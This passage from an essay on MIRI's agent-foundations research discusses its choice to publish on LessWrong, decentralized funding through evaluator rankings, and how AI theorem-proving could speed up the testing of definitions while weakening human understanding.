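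Speed was another reason for MIRI to put its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals. When one reader asked about this choice, another replied that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than the media. The first reader objected that MIRI had held these views for decades, and added that peer reviewers are experts in the subject, while the people who vote on a blog post often can't tell a true argument from a convincing one.

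The objection has some force here because a new definition can't be checked the way a proof can, so its reception depends heavily on who reads it. If most readers share the writer's assumptions, a definition could become popular for the wrong reasons. The forums do allow long public criticism, including the exchange in which Altair conceded several points, and conventional review would probably have missed some of what makes this work interesting. But the arguments are scattered. About nine years into MIRI's research, Rice and Manheim found that no single source listed the reasons for it, that researchers disagreed about how it was supposed to reduce risk, and that none of the academic fields it touches had fully evaluated it.

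Funding is becoming less centralized too. On Lightcone Commons, a platform for funding projects, evaluators publish rankings and donors choose whose rankings to follow. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), written by one of the evaluators, says that its author receives 2% of any money a donor directs through the author's ranking. The system could help unusual research, since a theorist needs to convince only one evaluator whom donors trust. But it also pays evaluators for attracting donors, whether or not their judgments are right.

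### What changes when AI can prove theorems

When Soares explained why MIRI wanted other lines of research, he said that agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician. That shortage may be ending, because AI can now prove hard theorems. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a LessWrong post from October 2026, studies agents that get stuck in bad arrangements with their own future selves, even when they value the future consistently. Its writer developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance", but still had to decide to treat self-sabotage as a kind of game between an agent's earlier and later selves, and the proofs don't establish whether that is the right way to think about it.

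A proof settles a question only when people agree on how to state it, and people in agent foundations mostly argue about how to state it. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from a definition of "agent", but not that the definition fits a language model. For example, critics of the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power disputed whether shuffling rewards among states represents anything about how developers give an AI its goals, but they never disputed the proof.

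Cheap proofs should still help people choose definitions, because one way to judge a definition is to see what follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction to meet two requirements and gained confidence in it when ten others turned out to follow. With an AI that proves or refutes such claims in an afternoon, a researcher could discard bad definitions much faster. Suppose finding a good one takes 20 attempts, each with half a month of thinking and two months of proofs:

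with proofs by hand: 20 × (0.5 + 2) = 50 months

with instant proofs: 20 × 0.5 = 10 months

The work goes five times as fast, and better proving can't speed it up further because the remaining time goes into thinking of definitions and deciding whether they capture the right idea. AI may come to help with that too, though its answers would be harder to check than proofs.

Handing deconfusion to an AI also carries a risk particular to this kind of research, because its purpose is to make people understand something. Soares valued logical induction more for what the researchers came to understand, partly by writing the paper, than for any theorem in it. A researcher who leaves the proofs to an AI might get the theorem without the understanding. A theory of agents that no person understood might still help an AI design safer systems, but people would then have to trust that AI, which is the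 problem they started with.

When MIRI let its team go in 2024, one reader argued that the research should be kept ready for when AI could speed it up. MIRI's leaders had judged that human mathematicians would take too long to do the work. That part of their reasoning is now out of date, but AI progress has also left theorists less time to use AI's help.
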